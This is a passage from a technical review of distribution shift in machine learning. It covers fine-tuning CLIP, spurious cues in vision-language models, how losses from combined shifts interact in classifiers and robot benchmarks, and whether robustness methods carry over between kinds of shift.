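The evidence for fine-tuning in general is better. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) fine-tuned CLIP with the same image-and-caption matching OpenAI used to train it. The resulting model had a macro F1 of 46.0 at new cameras, compared with 33.0 for the best ResNet50 on the leaderboard's top list. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) again found low zero-shot scores on the camera-trap and satellite data and large gains from fine-tuning.

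However, fine-tuning makes a model depend on the source data. Ordinary fine-tuning is ERM with a better starting point, so the model can lower its training error by using any attribute that predicts the label in the source data. On iWildCam, *AutoFT* reports that plain fine-tuning raised CLIP's macro F1 from 11.0 to 35.0 at new cameras and to 48.1 at the training cameras, creating a 13-point gap that did not exist before. The fine-tuned model is still a much better choice for an ecologist, because its score at new cameras is about three times as high.

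Fine-tuning can do net harm when the zero-shot model is already good. In the same study, plain fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.4%, but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted versions from 58.7% to 54.8%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a related problem when they fine-tuned CLIP on the biased CelebA data.

Several methods limit the damage. One is to average the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

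final weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights.

In *AutoFT*'s ImageNet test, this raised average accuracy on shifted images to 61.3%, higher than both the original and the fine-tuned model, and slightly improved source accuracy. On iWildCam, it did no better than plain fine-tuning, presumably because the original model had so little to contribute.

*AutoFT*'s own method searches for the best mixture of nine training objectives and penalties, evaluating each candidate on up to 1,000 labelled images from a shifted dataset. With the smaller version of CLIP, it scored 38.3 at new cameras, but only 35.8 when those labelled images came from the training cameras instead. Most of its gain over plain fine-tuning therefore depends on having labelled examples of the shift.

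In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) found that a minor technical choice can also affect robustness. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on five datasets, including the satellite images, the tumour slides and Waterbirds. Freezing the network's first layer, which holds less than 1% of its weights, raised average accuracy by 2.1 points on source-like images and by 8.0 points on shifted images. Good source accuracy is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has preserved a model's robustness.

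Jeon and colleagues report results for fine-tuned foundation models only on the natural datasets. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on their controlled source data, with and without each shift, would show how much of the zero-shot model's insensitivity to the shifts remains when, for example, colour predicts shape in 99% of the training images.

### Shortcuts that foundation models bring with them

Web images contain correlations too. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) describes a test in which CLIP has to tell spiders from crabs. On pictures of spiders with a beach in the background, CLIP was right about 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

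CounterAnimal, a dataset published in 2024, tests for this on a larger scale. It divides photographs of animals by whether the background is usual or unusual for the species. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP models do reasonably well on the usual backgrounds and significantly worse on the unusual ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found a gap of more than 5 points for every CLIP model it examined.

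The background may not be the main reason for the gap. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* also used a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings, and for some models the gap hardly changed, staying at around 10 points for one large CLIP model and 6 for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) measured which regions of a picture affected CLIP's answers and attributed the gap mostly to the angle of view, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. An animal in an unusual place may also be farther from the camera or partly turned away. CounterAnimal therefore seems to contain several shifts at once, although it was meant to isolate one.

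CLIP seems less prone to such shortcuts than an ordinary trained classifier. *From What to How* (2025) collected more than 220 cases in which some component of a CLIP model responded to the wrong thing. CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling real members of a class from images with a misleading cue. It was much worse when an image contained written words or when a label was ambiguous, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. These weaknesses come from classifying by text, so a network trained on numbered classes largely avoids them. Larger CLIP models did consistently better.

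### How newer models do

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for cues that mislead models as recent as OpenAI's o3, from spring 2025. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human annotators then picked out errors that a misleading cue could explain, such as answering that it is raining because the image shows an umbrella, even though the day is sunny. For each case, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the images with the cue.

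All 15 models tested did worse than guessing on the original 124 questions. Guessing would give 40.7%, the best models scored 37.9% and o3 scored 29.0%. GPT-4o was nearly guaranteed a low score because the questions came from its errors. The other models' scores are more informative, but questions that one model gets wrong may simply be hard.

On the generated images with the cue, o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Part of this difference may again come from selecting difficult cases. It would be fairer to compare against the matching images without the cue, but the main results don't include that comparison. Still, all 15 models dropped by at least 30 points, so larger training sets probably had not removed the problem by 2025.

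Warning the model helped somewhat. Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the generated images from 42.9% to 58.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about two points. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on generated images for some of the cues raised its accuracy on original questions with other cues from 35.2% to 78.4%.

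Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of looking past the dominant cue. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The most obvious cue in the fine-tuning images always points to a wrong answer, so fine-tuning may have partly taught the model to avoid obvious answers, which would be a new spurious correlation. Training on the original questions instead gave a smaller gain, to 45.6%, with no loss on ordinary questions.

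The best models of late 2026 make far fewer visual errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short questions that are easy for people, more than half of them about images. Every question comes in four closely related versions, so the results show how well a model handles small changes. However, the questions are not a test of distribution shift, and they don't include specialised material such as tumour slides.

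The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, even though the researchers had chosen questions that earlier models sometimes got wrong. On average, the same five answered all four versions of a question correctly, on four tries each, in 85.8% of cases. When one of the 12 best models made errors on a question, they were usually confined to one of its four versions. These errors look more like sensitivity to details of the picture or the wording than a missing ability.

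In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. This resembles a spurious correlation, because the wording of a well-known riddle almost always appears with its standard answer in the training data. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

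Longer reasoning did little to correct errors on vision tasks. Kelly and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, counting a family of questions as correct only if the model answered every one correctly. High effort raised the score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

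## Whether the losses from several shifts add up

None of these defences removes the losses completely. Suppose a new camera lowers a model's accuracy by 10 points and poor light lowers it by 15. Anyone planning to use the model needs to know whether both together will lower it by 15 points, 25 or perhaps 40. If losses combine predictably, testing each shift separately is enough. Otherwise every combination needs its own test, and ten possible shifts make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three.

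### How to measure an interaction

Measuring how two shifts combine takes four scores: S₀ with no shift, S_A and S_B with one shift each, and S_AB with both. The loss from a shift is the difference from S₀, so L_A = S₀ − S_A. There are three patterns to look for:

- One shift dominates: S_AB equals the smaller of S_A and S_B, so the milder shift costs nothing extra.
- The losses add: S_AB = S_A + S_B − S₀.
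- The losses exceed their sum: S_AB is lower than S_A + S_B − S₀.

Many results fall between dominance and addition. A natural prediction in that range is that each shift preserves the same fraction of successes whether or not the other shift is present, which gives S_AB = S_A × S_B / S₀. For example, if one shift lowers a score from 80 to 60 and the other lowers it from 80 to 40, the predicted score under both shifts is 40 with dominance, 30 with multiplication and 20 with addition.

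The interaction is the part of the joint loss that the separate losses do not predict, so it depends on which prediction we use:

additive interaction = (S_A + S_B − S₀) − S_AB

multiplicative interaction = (S_A × S_B / S₀) − S_AB

A positive interaction means the model does worse than predicted. When both shifts lower the score, the multiplicative prediction is higher than the additive one by L_A × L_B / S₀, so the two measures can have opposite signs. If the joint score in the example were 25, the additive interaction would be −5 and the multiplicative one +5.

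When one fixed model classifies altered versions of the same images, the additive interaction is the share of images it gets wrong only when both shifts are combined, minus the share it gets wrong under each shift alone. The second share is subtracted because the separate losses count those images twice. This leaves aside images that a shift happens to fix. A value of zero can therefore mean that the shifts affect different images, or that two opposite effects cancel.

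### Colour and rotation in handwritten digits

Kaur and colleagues tested an ERM model on coloured and rotated digits. It scored 30.9% when only colour shifted, 61.9% when only rotation shifted and 25.2% when both did. They did not report a score without any shift, so S₀ has to come from somewhere else. The table shows what three choices of S₀ imply.

| Reference score S₀ | Addition predicts | Multiplication predicts | Observed |
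|---|---|---|---|
| 67.6 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 25.2 |
| 75 | 17.8 | 25.5 | 25.2 |
| 85 | 7.8 | 22.5 | 25.2 |

The usual reference for the unshifted score is 75%, the best possible score without using colour. With this reference, multiplication predicts the joint score almost exactly, and the model does 7.4 points better than addition predicts. But 75% is a theoretical maximum, and the small network in this test may well fall short of it. If its real unshifted score were 67.6%, the losses would add exactly. One could also argue for 85%, which a model that relies on colour would score on new images from the training domains. The joint score is then better than both addition and multiplication predict.

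Scores below chance cause a further problem. Guessing gives 50% here, but a model that uses only colour scores 10% because colour usually points to the wrong label. Anything that makes such a model rely less on colour raises its score. Kaur and colleagues write that every method did worst with both shifts, yet four of the 16 methods scored higher on the digits with both shifts than with the colour shift alone. IB-ERM, a variant of ERM, rose the most, from 27.8% to 41.2%. Measuring accuracy relative to chance does not solve this. If we subtract 50 from every score and then multiply, we predict 40.9% for ERM under both shifts, which would mean that rotating the digits helps.

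### Toys and birds

The same researchers' toy test looks more like dominance. ERM scored 65.5% when lighting shifted, 78.6% when the viewing direction shifted and 64.0% when both did. The score under both shifts is only 1.5 points below the score for lighting alone, about one standard error of the difference. Since 5% of the labels are wrong, the best attainable score is about 95%. Starting from 95%, addition predicts 49.1% under both shifts and multiplication predicts 54.2%, both far below the observed 64.0%.

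The missing baseline matters here too, because the test domain also contains toys that the model has not seen. If the new toys alone lowered ERM's score to about 80%, the new viewing direction would lower it by less than two more points, and addition and multiplication would both fit the result. This seems unlikely, because CACM, the method that chooses a constraint for each attribute, scored 85.4% on new toys with the lighting shifted. New toys alone therefore probably don't lower a well-trained model's score to 80%. With 85.4% as the reference, addition predicts 58.7% and multiplication 60.3%, still below the observed 64.0%.

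On the bird images, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with only the background shifted and 37.0% when the weather changed as well. The interaction between the two shifts can't be calculated because weather was not tested alone. The losses would add up if weather alone lowered accuracy by 29 points, but weather could also be the dominant shift and lower accuracy to 37.0% by itself. The drop from adding the weather change also varied greatly between methods, from 9.5 points for Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, to 36.3 points for MLDG.

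Worst-group accuracy is also poorly suited to adding or multiplying, because the worst group can differ from one test to the next. For example, a new background may hurt waterbirds on land the most, while rain may hurt landbirds on water the most. Combining the scores would then mix losses from different sets of birds.

### Why a spurious correlation can hide another shift

Jeon and colleagues compare single and concurrent shifts across many methods. They rely mainly on dSprites and CelebA, the only datasets where they could keep the source sets about the same size across shifts (roughly 1,090 images for dSprites and 225 for CelebA). In Shapes3D, the source set has 624 images under low-data drift but 65 under a spurious correlation, so a comparison would mix the effect of the shift with the effect of having less data.

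They find that average accuracy falls as the number of shifts rises, but that adding another shift to a spurious correlation barely reduces it further. They also find that a spurious correlation alone reduces accuracy more than low-data drift and unseen data shift do together, although those two reduce it more together than either does alone.

The fall in average accuracy as the number of shifts grows is weak evidence that their losses add up. A spurious correlation is present in a third of the single-shift cases, two thirds of the two-shift cases and all of the three-shift cases. Suppose average accuracy is 50% with a spurious correlation, 70% with unseen data shift and 80% with low-data drift, and that accuracy under several shifts always equals accuracy under the hardest of them alone. The average would still fall from 66.7% with one shift to 56.7% with two and 50% with three, even though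 the losses never add up.

The example of coloured shapes shows why one shift can dominate. A classifier that uses only the object's colour gets a third of the target images right, and an unfamiliar purple background doesn't change this as long as the classifier can still recognise that colour.

Most models are probably not this extreme. Suppose a model goes by colour on a share c of the images, with accuracy f, and by shape on the rest. Its accuracy when it goes by shape is a on familiar backgrounds and b on new ones. Then

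score with the correlation alone = c × f + (1 − c) × a

score with the correlation and a new background = c × f + (1 − c) × b

The new background lowers the score by (1 − c) × (a − b), whereas a model that always went by shape would lose the full a − b. If c is 90%, f is one third, a is 100% and b is 80%, the correlation lowers the score from 100% to 40%, and the new background lowers it by only 2 more points, to 38%. Without the correlation, the same background would have lowered the score by 20 points.

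This calculation also connects dominance with multiplication. If we first subtract f from every score, the formula becomes exactly multiplicative:

S_AB − f = (S_A − f) × (S_B − f) / (S₀ − f)

Dominance occurs when the correlation has already pushed the score close to f, leaving little for the other shift to reduce. On the digits, f is 10%. With 75% as the reference, ERM's score under the colour shift implies that the model relied on colour for 68% of the images, and the formula predicts a score of 26.7% under both shifts. The observed score of 25.2% is within about one standard error of that prediction.

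The explanation fits the toys less well. Lighting and label are unrelated in that test domain, so a model that relied only on lighting would score about 20% on the five classes. From a reference of 95%, the formula predicts 55.6% accuracy with both shifts, which is 8.4 points too low. The toys that are hard to recognise from a new direction may mostly be ones the model already got wrong because of the lighting, or the reference may be too high.

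If the explanation is right, a model that resists the spurious correlation should lose more when the other shift is added, as CACM did on the toys. Adding the new viewing direction to the lighting shift lowered its score by 15.8 points, compared with an average of 3.5 points for the other 15 methods. CACM still scored highest with both shifts, so a small extra loss does not show that a method is robust.

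On the digits, CACM lost more accuracy to both shifts together than the sum of its losses to each one alone. Measured from the 75% ceiling, it lost 4.6 points to colour and 12.6 to rotation, but 20.9 to both. Measuring from a lower accuracy would make the excess over the sum larger. Part of the excess may come from the training procedure, because Kaur and colleagues gave both penalties the same weight, and the best weight for colour may not be the best for rotation.

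### When losses should compound

When a task requires two steps and each shift affects a different one, the joint loss can be larger than either separate loss but smaller than their sum. For example, a robot that has to find a cup and then plan a path to it succeeds in 81% of trials if each step independently works 90% of the time. Dim light that halves its success at finding the cup lowers the overall rate to 40.5%, as does an unusual starting position that halves its success at planning. Because the success rates of the two steps multiply, both shifts together lower the overall rate to 20.25%. The joint loss is 60.75 percentage points, while the separate losses add up to 81.

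The combined loss from two shifts exceeds the sum of their separate losses when one feature serves as a backup for another. Suppose a model can recognise an animal from either its outline or its markings, and each is normally unreadable in 10% of photographs, independently of the other. The model then fails on 1% of photographs. Fog that makes the outline unreadable in half the photographs raises the failure rate to 5%, and so does darkness that makes the markings unreadable in half. With both shifts, the model fails on 25%. Each shift alone adds four percentage points to the failure rate, but together they add 24, three times the sum of their separate effects.

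A model with such backups can look very robust when tested on one shift at a time. By contrast, a model that relies on a single misleading feature does so badly on one shift that the others seem harmless.

### Robots under many changes at once

Robotics provides some of the most direct tests, because a researcher can change several things about a scene without changing the trained model. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) used 20 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a wine bottle in a rack, and changed up to 14 factors, including object colour, lighting, camera position and friction. Four of their five models learned from demonstrations without any of these changes. Success rates fell by 30% to 50% when factors were changed one at a time and by at least 75% when all were changed together.

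Pumacay and colleagues conclude that the losses compound to some extent, but the joint loss is far smaller than the separate losses would suggest. If each factor removed 30% of the successes, adding the losses would leave no successes after four factors, while multiplying them would leave 17% after five factors and less than 1% after fourteen. PerAct, a model that works from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, fell from 34.5% to 6.4%, so it kept about 19% of its successes. Fourteen equal and independent losses of 11% each would have the same effect. The factors probably differ a lot in size, and some do not apply to every task.

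It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity. PerAct's success rate rose from 6.4% to 27.5% when the researchers trained it on scenes with all the changes. The remaining gap of seven points suggests that the altered tasks are harder in themselves, though 100 demonstrations per task may also be too few for such varied scenes. A success rate of 6.4% also leaves little room for further loss. The researchers did not measure interaction between the shifts, and they trained each model only once.

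In the same study's real-robot trials, changing the colour of the object the robot had to handle was enough alone to lower PerAct's success by 82.6%, about as much as all the simulated changes together.

### Two studies of pairs, with opposite conclusions

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tested pairs of changes directly. In simulation, they tried all 21 pairs of seven factors on three tasks, with five training runs for each task. For each pair they calculated

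(S_AB − smaller of S_A and S_B) / smaller of S_A and S_B,

which is zero when the harder factor dominates. For 16 of the 21 pairs, the result was between −6% and +6%. Some pairs were even easier than the harder factor alone, such as new lighting with new distractor objects. They conclude that most pairs do not compound and that researchers can study the factors individually.

This measure can't always distinguish dominance from multiplication. If the successes multiply, it equals minus the fraction of successes that the milder factor removes by itself. When that factor removes only 4%, the measure would be −4% under multiplication, which Xie and colleagues count as no compounding. In their simulations, the largest loss from a single factor was about 40 points after training in five environments but less than 10 points after training in 100, so compounding was harder to detect with more training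 environments.

Their real-robot results have a similar limit. The robot picked up objects in 91.7% of trials in familiar conditions and in 52.8% with a new table texture.

| Added to the new table texture | Success with that change alone | Addition predicts | Multiplication predicts | Observed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 88.9 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 55.6 |
| New distractor objects | 80.6 | 41.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 |

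Both pairs score close to the 52.8% that dominance predicts. But the score for new textures comes from three textures with 12 trials each, so one success is worth 2.8 points. If the pairs also had 36 trials each, the dominance and addition predictions for the distractors differ by only four trials. The robot results are compatible with all the simple predictions.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model succeeded in 97.1% of standard simulated tasks. They applied six kinds of change one at a time and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials for each test. They left out changes to the instruction because the model makes little use of it. On one group of tasks, its success rate hardly changed when they removed the instruction. A shift in something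 that a model does not use does not lower its performance, as with the colour-only classifier and the background.

Their measure is a covariance between the two changes among successful trials. It simplifies to

(S₀ × S_AB − S_A × S_B) / (S₀ + S_A + S_B + S_AB)²,

which is zero exactly when the successes multiply and negative when the model does worse than that. They report a negative value throughout, and in their statistical test 12 of the 15 pairs differed significantly from zero. The table compares six pairs with the simple predictions, using 97.1% as the reference. "Robot" means a new starting position of the arm, and "layout" means moved or added objects.

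| Pair | Dominance | Multiplication | Addition | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and background | 71.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 | 51.1 |
| Camera and background | 57.3 | 50.6 | 46.0 | 37.7 |
| Layout and light | 71.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 57.2 |
| Camera and noise | 57.3 | 42.2 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Robot and layout | 39.1 | 28.9 | 13.8 | 24.4 |
| Camera and robot | 39.1 | 23.1 | −0.7 | 19.1 |

All 15 pairs did worse than multiplication predicts, by between 3 and 13 points, but only seven did worse than addition predicts. The reference, which is the model's success rate on standard tasks, comes from a different experiment in the same paper. If it were 100%, all 15 pairs would still fall below the multiplication prediction, but only four would fall below the addition prediction, so the comparison with addition is less secure.

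The sum of the separate losses is a poor benchmark for the combined loss when the separate losses are large. In the last row, adding the losses from a new camera position and a new arm position gives a negative predicted success rate, so the combined loss could not have exceeded the sum however badly the model did. The pairs whose combined loss did exceed the sum mostly involve milder changes, such as noise and a new background.

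Backup features could explain some of these results. OpenVLA-OFT uses one camera that overlooks the scene and another on the robot's wrist. Moving the overhead camera lowered its performance by 37.4 points, compared with 78.5 points for a version without the wrist camera, so the wrist view does seem to compensate. Noise or a new background might then lower performance more, because the model has less information left to use. The evidence is mixed. Moving the camera and changing the background together lowered performance by more than the sum of their separate losses, but moving the camera and adding noise lowered it by less.

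### A grid of physical conditions

In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict how a physical system, such as a fluid or a wave, changes over time. They varied the time step between frames and the complexity of the starting state, with five levels of each, giving 25 combinations. The models trained on only three of these: short steps with simple states, medium steps with moderately complex states, and long steps with complex states. The lowest and highest levels of each factor were outside the training range.

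The table gives the average relative error over 20 model variants and eight kinds of physical system, after training on equal amounts of data from the three conditions. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is as bad as predicting zero everywhere.

| Test conditions | Error |
|---|---|
| The three training conditions | 0.225 |
| New combinations of familiar levels | 0.282 |
| New starting complexity only | 0.287 |
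| New time step only | 0.428 |
| Both new | 0.419 |

The time step has the larger effect. Starting from an error of 0.225, addition predicts 0.490 when both are new. The average over all nine conditions within the training range, about 0.263, is a fairer starting point because the single-shift rows also contain unfamiliar combinations. Addition then predicts 0.452, which is still too high. The two other training mixtures gave the same pattern. An average error of 0.42 is some way below 1, so a ceiling on the error is probably not the main reason addition predicts too much.

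These averages combine very different conditions. A new starting state can be simpler or more complex than anything in training, so easier states could offset the harm from harder ones. But the finer-grained results give some support for dominance. For the wave equation, errors at the new time steps stayed around nine times the training level across most starting states.

No single shift can explain the loss in the row for new combinations. Every level in that row occurred in training, but the error rose by a quarter because the models had never been trained on those levels together. Chu and colleagues could detect this because they tested the whole grid. If they had changed one factor at a time from a single standard condition, they might have attributed the loss to whichever factor they changed.

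### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Xie and colleagues compare against dominance and Fei and colleagues against multiplication, so two shifts whose effects multiply exactly would count as compounding in the first study but as no interaction in the second. The baseline doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because even on Xie and colleagues' measure, the 15 pairs in LIBERO-Plus range from −18% to −51%, far outside the ±6% that covers most of the earlier study's pairs.

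Severity probably explains more. A new background, the mildest change in the LIBERO-Plus pair tests, lowered performance by about 11 points on its own, compared with 3 points on the real robot. LIBERO-Plus includes camera positions up to twice as far away or 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. Xie and colleagues moved the camera by at most 2.5 centimetres along each axis in their narrowest simulated range, and found that the loss grew quickly as they widened it. The same two factors could therefore seem independent at one severity and compound at another.

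The kind of task may matter less than how familiar the model is with the factors that shift. A robot has more ways to fail than a classifier because it has to get many steps right in a row, but the two studies of pairs both used robot arms and still disagreed. On the real robot, Xie and colleagues chose the pairs of factors that varied most in the training data, and a model that has seen many tables and distractors may cope better with new ones.

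A more basic difference between the robot and image studies is whether they retrain the model. Fei and colleagues test one trained model in different scenes, so the joint loss reflects how the changes affect that model. Jeon and colleagues keep the target data fixed and train a new model on each set of source data. Adding a spurious correlation changes what the model learns, and a background that would cause errors in a model using shape may barely affect one that has learned to use colour. Their finding that spurious correlations dominate therefore doesn't imply that the most severe change in a robot's surroundings will also make the others harmless.

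These differences also suggest which combinations are worth testing. An interaction is hard to see if either shift alone barely lowers the model's score or brings it close to the minimum. The most informative tests would pair shifts that each lower the score moderately, include the unshifted baseline that several of these studies omit, and use enough trials to distinguish the predictions.

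## Whether robustness to one shift carries over to another

Nobody can test a model under every combination of shifts, so it matters whether a method that helps under one shift also helps under others. Jeon and colleagues found that it usually does. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models in a similar design and found that the best method changes with the dataset and the shift. Ye and colleagues found no algorithm that beat ERM on both of the shifts they compared. The three studies tested different claims, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

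### Same sign, same ranking or one best method

Suppose method A gains 6 points over ERM under a spurious correlation and 1 point under an unseen data shift, while method B gains 2 and 5 points, respectively. Both methods improve on ERM under both shifts, but A is better under the spurious correlation and B is better under the unseen data shift.

A ranking of methods that stayed the same under every shift would be the strongest result. It would imply that one method is always best and, if the ranking includes ERM, that each other method is either always better or always worse than ERM. Neither weaker result implies a fixed ranking. For example, one method could always come first while the others changed places.

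Jeon and colleagues check whether each method's average accuracy is above or below that of a plain ResNet18 under each shift. They conclude that a method that helps under one shift tends to help under others, including shifts it was not designed for.

Wiles and colleagues found no single method that was best under every shift, which is also evidence against a fixed ranking. Under spurious correlation, the best method was an augmentation based on CycleGAN, a network that learns to redraw an image with a different attribute value, such as another colour. Under low-data drift, pre-training was best. Under unseen data shift, pre-training again did well overall, but augmentation or DANN was best on the tumour slides, and a vision transformer or a simple fully connected network was best on the camera traps.

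Their results partly support the claim about signs, because ImageNet-style augmentation generally helped under all three shifts. Jeon and colleagues' view that some methods are useful under many shifts is therefore compatible with Wiles and colleagues' view that none is always the best choice.

Wiles and colleagues also found that results depend on which attribute is the label. On dSprites, every method predicted colour perfectly for unseen shapes, but unseen colours caused errors when the label was shape. "Robust to unseen data shift" is therefore too broad a description of any method.

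### What averages can hide

Jeon and colleagues average each gain over five datasets. A method that gained 10 points on one dataset and lost 2 points on each of the other four would still have an average gain of 0.4 points. If this happened under every shift, the method would look consistently helpful even though it hurt performance on four of the five datasets.

A general improvement in accuracy also looks like robustness to every shift. Suppose an augmentation adds 7 points when there is no shift, and 9, 7 and 5 points under three different shifts. The drop in accuracy caused by the shift gets smaller for the first, stays the same for the second and grows for the third, even though accuracy rises under all three. General improvement probably explains some of the consistency, since augmentation also helped when there was no shift.

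The three natural datasets allow a check of the claim about signs without averaging. Of 16 pre-trained algorithms, counting two versions of CausIRL separately, AutoAugment and ADA do better than a pre-trained ResNet50 on all three datasets, and UBNet, PnD, GroupDRO, BPA and IRM do worse on all three. About five of the 16 would be this consistent by chance if the results on the three datasets were unrelated, so these seven only weakly support the claim.

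Rankings carry over between some of these datasets much better than between others. The table gives the rank correlations for the same 17 models. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no relation.

| Datasets compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Camera traps and satellite images | 0.75 |
| Satellite images and tumour slides | 0.35 |
| Camera traps and tumour slides | 0.13 |

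Jeon and colleagues classify both the camera-trap and the satellite data as low-data drift plus unseen data shift, so the agreement between results on the two may mean that similar shifts favour similar methods. Both datasets also have many classes, which could explain the agreement equally well. A different method came first on each of the three datasets. L2D, for example, came first on the tumour slides but 12th and 13th on the other two.

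### Diversity shift and correlation shift compared

Ye and colleagues tested 15 specialised algorithms and ERM on seven datasets. By their estimates, diversity shift (new features) dominates in PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17. Correlation shift (familiar features that go with different labels) dominates in coloured digits, a version of CelebA, and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles). They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm on each dataset and repeated the whole search three times.

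An algorithm scores +1 on a dataset if it beats ERM by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it falls short by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the total scores and average accuracies for ERM and six of the other algorithms. RSC trains a network while suppressing the features the network relies on most.

| | Diversity: score | Diversity: accuracy | Correlation: score | Correlation: accuracy |
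|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 70.5 | 0 | 63.1 |
| RSC | +2 | 71.1 | −1 | 61.4 |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7 | −1 | 68.5 |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4 | −2 | 62.0 |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0 | +1 | 71.7 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | 68.9 | +1 | 63.7 |
| DANN | −2 | 69.6 | −3 | 59.7 |

Only five of the 15 algorithms have a positive score on either side, and all five have a negative score on the other. This is evidence against all three claims, at least for specialised algorithms.

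However, the scores can depend on tiny differences in accuracy. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero, so SagNet earns a full point there for beating ERM by only 0.1 percentage points. MMD scores +2 for diversity shift because it beats ERM by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points on three datasets, although it trails by 4.3 percentage points on the fourth. By average accuracy, MMD is worse than ERM under diversity shift and better under correlation shift, which is the reverse of its scores.

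That better average comes entirely from the coloured digits, where MMD scored 50.7% and ERM 29.9%. The digits task has two classes, so MMD did about as well as guessing. The positive scores for VREx and GroupDRO also come from the digits, since neither differed clearly from ERM on CelebA or NICO. Ye and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

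Across the 15 algorithms, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.1, so an algorithm's success under one kind of shift barely predicts its success under the other. The scores don't show a general trade-off either, since that would give a strongly negative correlation.

### The same method under one shift and two

The table shows how many points IRM and Mixup gained or lost compared with ERM in the tests by Kaur and colleagues. The bird scores are for the worst group.

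| Data | What shifts | ERM | IRM | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | colour | 30.9 | +19.1 | −5.8 |
| Digits | rotation | 61.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Digits | colour and rotation | 25.2 | +14.4 | −4.1 |
| Toys | lighting | 65.5 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Toys | viewing direction | 78.6 | −2.9 | +1.8 |
| Toys | lighting and viewing direction | 64.0 | −2.3 | −6.9 |
| Birds | background | 66.0 | −4.8 | +8.2 |
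| Birds | background and weather | 37.0 | +0.7 | +27.7 |

Each method gained accuracy in four tests and lost accuracy in four. IRM's largest gain only raised accuracy to 50.0%, the same as guessing. IRM seems to have stopped the model from using colour without getting it to use shape. With both shifts, its accuracy was 39.6%, still below chance, with a standard error of 6.7 points.

A method that helps under each shift alone can help much more or do harm when both occur, so testing shifts separately can mislead. On the toys, Mixup was slightly better than ERM when only the lighting or only the viewing direction shifted, but 6.9 points worse when both did, a loss more than three times its standard error. On the birds, Mixup gained much more with two shifts than with one.

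CACM is the only method that beat ERM in all eight tests, but it adapts to each attribute, so it isn't a fixed remedy that carries over from one shift to another.

### When fixing one weakness exposes another

Li and colleagues reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that reducing a model's reliance on one misleading attribute can increase its reliance on another. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen in a simple linear model where features vote on the label. A feature that agrees with the label in a share ρ of the source images gets the weight

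s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

If the core feature, which really identifies the class, is clearly visible, the model is right whenever

s_core + Σ s (shortcuts that agree with the label) − Σ s (shortcuts that disagree) > 0.

Training on images with randomly replaced backgrounds reduces the background's weight to zero and leaves the other weights alone.

Suppose a model classifies cars by adding weighted votes from three features, with a weight of 2 for the car itself, 3 for the background and 1.5 for a nearby object. These weights correspond to features that agree with the label in about 88%, 95% and 82% of the source images. The table gives the total vote, and the model is right when that total is positive.

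| Which shortcuts agree with the label | No replacement | Object replaced at random | Background replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Object only | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Background only | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Without randomisation, the model classifies three of the four kinds of image correctly. Randomising the object reduces this to two, because the model had needed both the car and the object to outweigh a misleading background, whose weight has not changed. Randomising the background instead makes the model correct on all four, so it is better to randomise the strongest shortcut first.

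In the example, randomising the object lowers average accuracy from 75% to 50% if all four kinds of image are equally common. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal the harm, because it is 0% both before and after. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as training covers more shortcuts.

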